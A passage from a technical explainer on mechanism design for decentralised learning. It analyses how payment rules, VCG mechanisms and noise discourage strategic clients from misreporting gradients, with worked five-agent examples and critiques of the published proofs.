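Charging for size also gives agents a reason to send smaller gradients. If agent 5 halves its gradient at 3.2, it saves 139C in that round. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that agents never scale their gradients down.

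In their experiments, Chakarov and colleagues used a constant C instead of the schedule from the theorem. On the handwriting and Shakespeare data, when C was large enough, the manipulating client became worse off the more it scaled up its gradients. The payments also worked on tweets, when the server combined gradients by a median, and when clients trained locally between rounds.

### Neighbours who pay each other

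A ring of agents has no server to collect gradients or charges. Chen and Wang instead use transfers between neighbours, who calculate the amounts from the parameters they already exchange.

At the end of round t, each agent has its own last three parameter vectors and those of its neighbours. For agent i, both sides of a link calculate

Δᵢ(t) = ‖xᵢ(t+1) − 2xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)‖²

The expression inside the norm is the second difference, the change in the agent's step from one round to the next. If Δᵢ is larger than Δⱼ, agent i pays agent j an amount C(t)(Δᵢ − Δⱼ). Otherwise, agent j pays agent i. An agent makes this comparison separately with each neighbour.

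Suppose the five agents have been training truthfully with exact gradients and a fixed step size of 0.01, and their copies have settled. In the next round, agent 5 triples its gradient:

| Agent | x(t−1) | x(t) | x(t+1) | Second difference | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.418 | 3.418 | 3.681 | 0.263 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 3.135 | 3.135 | 3.135 | 0 | 0 |

With C = 100, agent 5 pays agent 1 about 6.93. It pays agent 4 the same, because agent 4's copy hasn't moved either.

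Agents 1 and 5 both hold all six numbers in the table, so each can check the other's arithmetic, and neither has to report anything new that it could falsify. The payments sum to zero because whatever one agent pays goes to its neighbour.

Chen and Wang use second differences because honest agents' copies also change. A copy that goes from 3.0 to 3.1 to 3.2 has first differences of 0.1 but a second difference of zero. In their analysis, the part of Δ caused by a lie is of order η(t)², while the part caused by honest progress is of order η(t)⁴. With first differences, both would be of order η(t)².

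### Why a big lie costs more than it gains

An error of size e in the gradient moves the agent's copy by η(t)e. This increases the agent's reward roughly in proportion to η(t)e, but it raises the payment in proportion to C(t)η(t)²e². Because the gain is linear in e and the payment is quadratic, misreporting is profitable only when the error is small.

The table shows this for agent 5 in the last round of the example above, with C = 100 and payments to both neighbours.

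| Scaling factor | Fall in agent 5's loss | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | about 0 |
| 3 | 3.40 | 13.86 | −10.47 |

Agent 5's best factor is about 1.25. Raising C to 1,000 lowers this factor to about 1.025 and the net gain to 0.02. The designer can set C as high as they like, but no finite C makes agent 5 exactly truthful in this noiseless case.

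### What Chen and Wang prove

Lemma 2 sets C(t) so that the most profitable lie shrinks as training goes on. Step sizes follow η(t) = η₀/(t+1)ᵛ, with v between 1/2 and 2/3. A second sequence, s(t) = 1/(t+1)ʳ, controls how fast the permitted lie shrinks, with r between 1 − v and v. The coefficient is

C(t) = 4L √(6 d(t+1)) / (n η(t) s(t) δ)

Here L is the fastest rate at which any agent's reward can change with the model, and n is the smallest number of neighbours any agent has. The factor d limits how much an early change to one copy can grow by the end of training:

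d(t) = exp( 20H²η₀² t^(1−2v) / ((1 − ρ)(2v − 1)) )

where H is the fastest rate at which any agent's gradient can change and ρ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the mixing matrix in absolute value. The lemma also needs convex losses, a symmetric mixing matrix and a small enough η₀.

Under these conditions, Chen and Wang conclude that any action that doesn't lower an agent's net utility is s(t)δ-truthful, as long as the other agents are truthful. Since s(t) falls to zero, the largest manipulation an agent can make without lowering its net utility also falls to zero.

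Theorem 1 gives convergence rates for agents that stay within this limit. For strongly convex losses, the expected squared distance between each agent's copy and the network's optimum falls at least as fast as 1/Tᵛ. For other convex losses, the average excess loss over the run falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1−v). Training reaches the exact optimum because the distortions in the agents' reports shrink to zero along with the step sizes.

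According to Theorem 2, the protocol is ε-incentive compatible with ε of order

(v + r)Lδ / (v + r − 1)

however long training lasts. The reasoning is that the gain from a lie in round t is of order η(t)s(t)δ, which falls as 1/t^(v+r). These gains have a finite sum because v + r is greater than 1. With the values used in the experiments, v = 0.55 and r = 0.51, the bound is about 18Lδ before the constants that the order notation leaves out.

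### The experiments with payments

In Chen and Wang's handwriting and Shakespeare experiments, payments reduced the two manipulators' gains from scaling their gradients and adding noise, and a large C made truthfulness their best choice. When the manipulators chose the amounts of scaling and noise that maximised their net utility, payments also lessened the rise in training loss and the fall in test accuracy.

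These runs used the coefficient 10⁻⁶ s(t)²(t+1)²ᵛ/δ², which has s(t) in the numerator, whereas the C(t) from Lemma 2 has it in the denominator. On handwriting, with δ = 10⁻⁴, the coefficient equals 100(t+1)^0.08, which roughly doubles over 10,000 rounds. The factor 1/(η(t)s(t)) in Lemma 2 grows about 17,000-fold over the same period. The experiments are encouraging evidence for a nearly constant charge, but they don't test the schedule that the theorems require.

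### Fresh noise in every round

The proof of Lemma 2 needs a truthful agent's second differences to be very small. To show this, Chen and Wang assume that an agent's stochastic gradient changes by at most H times the distance its model has moved. That would be true if the agent used the same data sample in both rounds. With a new sample each round, the gradient changes even if the model has not moved.

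In the five-agent example with a step size of 0.01 and samples whose standard deviation is 10, noise alone gives a truthful agent an expected Δ of 0.177, more than twice the 0.069 that agent 5's tripled gradient produces in the noiseless case. The missing term is of order η(t)², the same order as the effect of a lie. With this term included, the proof no longer shows that profitable lies shrink to zero, only that they stay below a level set by the noise.

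The conclusion survives better than the proof does, at least for scaling in a single round. An agent that multiplies its gradient by *a* multiplies the noise too, and so raises its expected Δ by approximately

η²[(a − 1)²‖∇f‖² + (a² − 1)σ²]

where ∇f is its exact gradient and σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise. The second term is much larger than the first for small exaggerations. In the last round of the noisy example with C = 100, a factor of 1.1 raises agent 5's expected payment by about 1.8 and lowers its expected loss by less than 0.2. Truthfulness is now its best choice, whereas without noise it preferred a factor of 1.25.

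This calculation assumes that agent 5 chooses *a* before it sees its gradient. Suppose instead that it sees the gradient first. Its last two values were 3.2 and 3.5, averaging with its neighbours gives 3.45, and its honest gradient step is +0.1. The honest result is 3.55, which has a second difference of −0.25. If agent 5 triples the step, it reaches 3.75 and the second difference is −0.05. It therefore pays less in that round by exaggerating than by being honest, though it may pay more in the next one.

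### Exaggerating slowly

A more serious problem arises when an agent lies for many rounds. Chen and Wang calculate the payment for a lie as though the agent had been truthful in the two previous rounds, and they add up these one-round results in Theorem 2. But an agent that also lied in those rounds can have a perfectly smooth path, so second differences, which only detect changes of pace, can miss the lie.

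In the noiseless example with C = 100, tripling the gradient for one round costs agent 5 about 51 in total, because its copy also moves sharply back towards the others afterwards. If it instead raises its factor evenly from 1 to 3 over 1,000 rounds and keeps it there, its payments total less than 0.0001, while the loss of its own copy falls from 43.3 to 20.6.

Shrinking steps and a growing C(t) don't prevent this. If agent 5 makes the change smoothly between rounds T and 2T, its second differences are of order 1/T², and their squares sum to order 1/T³ over those T rounds. C(t) grows more slowly than t^(4/3), so the total payment tends to zero as T increases. Agent 5's loss still falls from 46.24 to 23.59. Exact gradients satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 2, and δ can be as small as we like, so this example contradicts the theorem.

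Noise again helps the network, because in the noisy example agent 5's tripled noise costs it roughly 240 per round at C = 100, even if its average path is smooth. So the rule can deter persistent scaling, but by penalising amplified noise, which is not the mechanism the proof describes.

The payment rule can't deter an agent that adds a steady bias without amplifying its noise. If agent 5 gradually changes the preferred value it pretends to have from 10 to 44, which brings the model to 10, its gradients are as noisy as before, so it pays almost nothing extra. Chen and Wang's action set doesn't include this lie.

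The rule of Chakarov and colleagues, which is based on squared gradients, would charge agent 5 for this in every round, because its false gradient at x = 10 is −68. But it would also charge a truthful agent 5 in every round for having unusual data. A rule based on second differences would charge for neither steady exaggeration nor steady honest differences.

### What honest agents pay

Honest agents may still have to pay when payments are based on second differences. Suppose all five copies start at 0 and the first step size is 0.01. Agent 5's honest first step is 0.2, agent 4's is 0.06 and agent 1's is 0. With C = 100, agent 5 pays 3.64 to agent 4 and 4.00 to agent 1.

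The C(t) from Lemma 2 would make this far worse. With v = 0.55, δ = 1 and L = 20, which is enough for models between 0 and 10, C starts at about 10,800. Agent 5 would pay about 824 in the first round, although its loss is only 100 then. With a first step size of 0.1, C would start at about 15 million. Smaller steps reduce the payments but slow training.

To calculate C(t), the agents also need L, H and ρ, which none of them can easily find out. L and H describe the steepest reward and the most sharply curved loss in the whole network, and ρ depends on the complete mixing matrix. A cautious guess raises everyone's payments, and a low one weakens the guarantee.

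Agents with noisier data also pay more. In the noisy example, an honest agent whose samples have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10 pays about 89 per round at C = 100. Chen and Wang prove that expected payments tend to zero in the long run, but this agent's payments fall only as 1/t^(v−r), where v − r is less than 1/3, so their total grows without limit. Chen and Wang acknowledge that stronger truthfulness requires larger payments and that some agents may then not want to take part. Incentive compatibility doesn't ensure that agents will take part, because it covers the choice between lying and telling the truth within the network but not the option of leaving.

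Noisy agents' payments go to quiet ones, which rewards doing nothing. Chen and Wang argue that the rule discourages free-riding because a zero gradient doesn't reliably produce a smaller Δ than a neighbour's. In the noisy example, however, an agent that skips its gradient receives about 30 per round at C = 100, far more than the 0.02 or so that agent 4 loses by free-riding. A malicious agent could collect the same income. The guarantee also holds only while all the other agents are truthful.

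### Paying for the harm done to others

Economists have an older solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each agent pays for the harm its participation does to everyone else. In the five-agent example, agents 1 to 4 have a total loss of 16.56 at x = 3.2. Without agent 5, they would settle at x = 1.5, with a total loss of 5. A truthful agent 5 therefore pays the difference, 11.56.

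| What agent 5 reports | Model | Its loss | Its payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its true loss function | 3.20 | 46.24 | 11.56 | 57.80 |
| Three times its true loss function | 5.14 | 23.59 | 53.08 | 76.67 |
| A preferred value of 44 | 10.00 | 0 | 289.00 | 289.00 |

Apart from a constant that agent 5 can't influence, its total cost is the total loss of all five agents. It therefore minimises its own cost by minimising the total loss, whatever the others report. This removes its incentive to report the false preferred value of 44 or to scale its gradients. However, the payments don't sum to zero. If all five agents are truthful, they pay a total of 15.70, and this money has to leave the network.

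Zhong and Angeli adapt this mechanism to training without a server. The agents train once all together and once more without each agent in turn, so five agents need six runs. A central authority then takes the median of the agents' final models in each run, asks the agents for their losses at these models, and calculates the payments.

The extra runs give agents a new way to cheat. For example, agent 1 can claim that it would have had a very large negative loss without agent 5, so that agent 5 appears to have done enormous harm and has to pay for it. Zhong and Angeli show that when agents can do this, the only pure-strategy equilibria have a single agent taking part.

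Their remedy is a filter that checks whether all the gradients an agent reports, across all the runs, could come from one convex function. An agent that fails the check pays a fine. The design assumes exact gradients. If agents estimated gradients from random samples, an honest agent would often fail, because noise can easily put two gradients of the same convex function in the wrong order.

### Incentives without side payments

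Repeated interaction can also encourage honesty. Akbay and Zhang (2022), in *Distributed Learning with Strategic Users*, treat training as a repeated game between a server and its users. The server can't verify the gradients, so it uses the reports to estimate the true gradient and judge which users are cooperating, and adjusts their rewards accordingly. It uses zero-determinant strategies, which let one player in a repeated game tie the other's long-run payoff to its own. The agents on a ring have no server to do this, and each sees only its neighbours' parameters.

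Another approach makes lying less useful by reducing each agent's influence. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) does this without a server or payments. In its setting, each agent makes its own decision, but its cost also depends on the average of everyone's decisions. For example, when drivers charge electric cars, total demand sets the price. A driver who wants to charge after midnight can overstate how much electricity the household will use then. The algorithm then moves other drivers' charging to before midnight, which lowers the price after midnight for the driver who lied.

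To limit this, agents add random noise to every message they send. The noise provides joint differential privacy: a change in one agent's input can change the probability of any set of outcomes for the *other* agents by at most a fixed factor. A lie then has little effect on what the others do, so the liar gains little from it. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible gain stays below a fixed bound however long training runs. Ordinary differential privacy would also limit how much an agent's input affects its own result, leaving the agent no reason to report truthfully.

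Adding noise reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between truthfulness and convergence, and Chen and Wang cite the loss of accuracy as a reason to prefer payments. Noise also suits car charging better than it suits a shared model. Each driver has a separate charging plan, which can depend fully on that driver's needs while those needs barely affect anyone else's plan. In decentralised SGD, all copies of the model are supposed to agree, so noise that hides agent 5's influence on the other agents' copies also removes most of what agent 5's honest data could contribute to its own copy.
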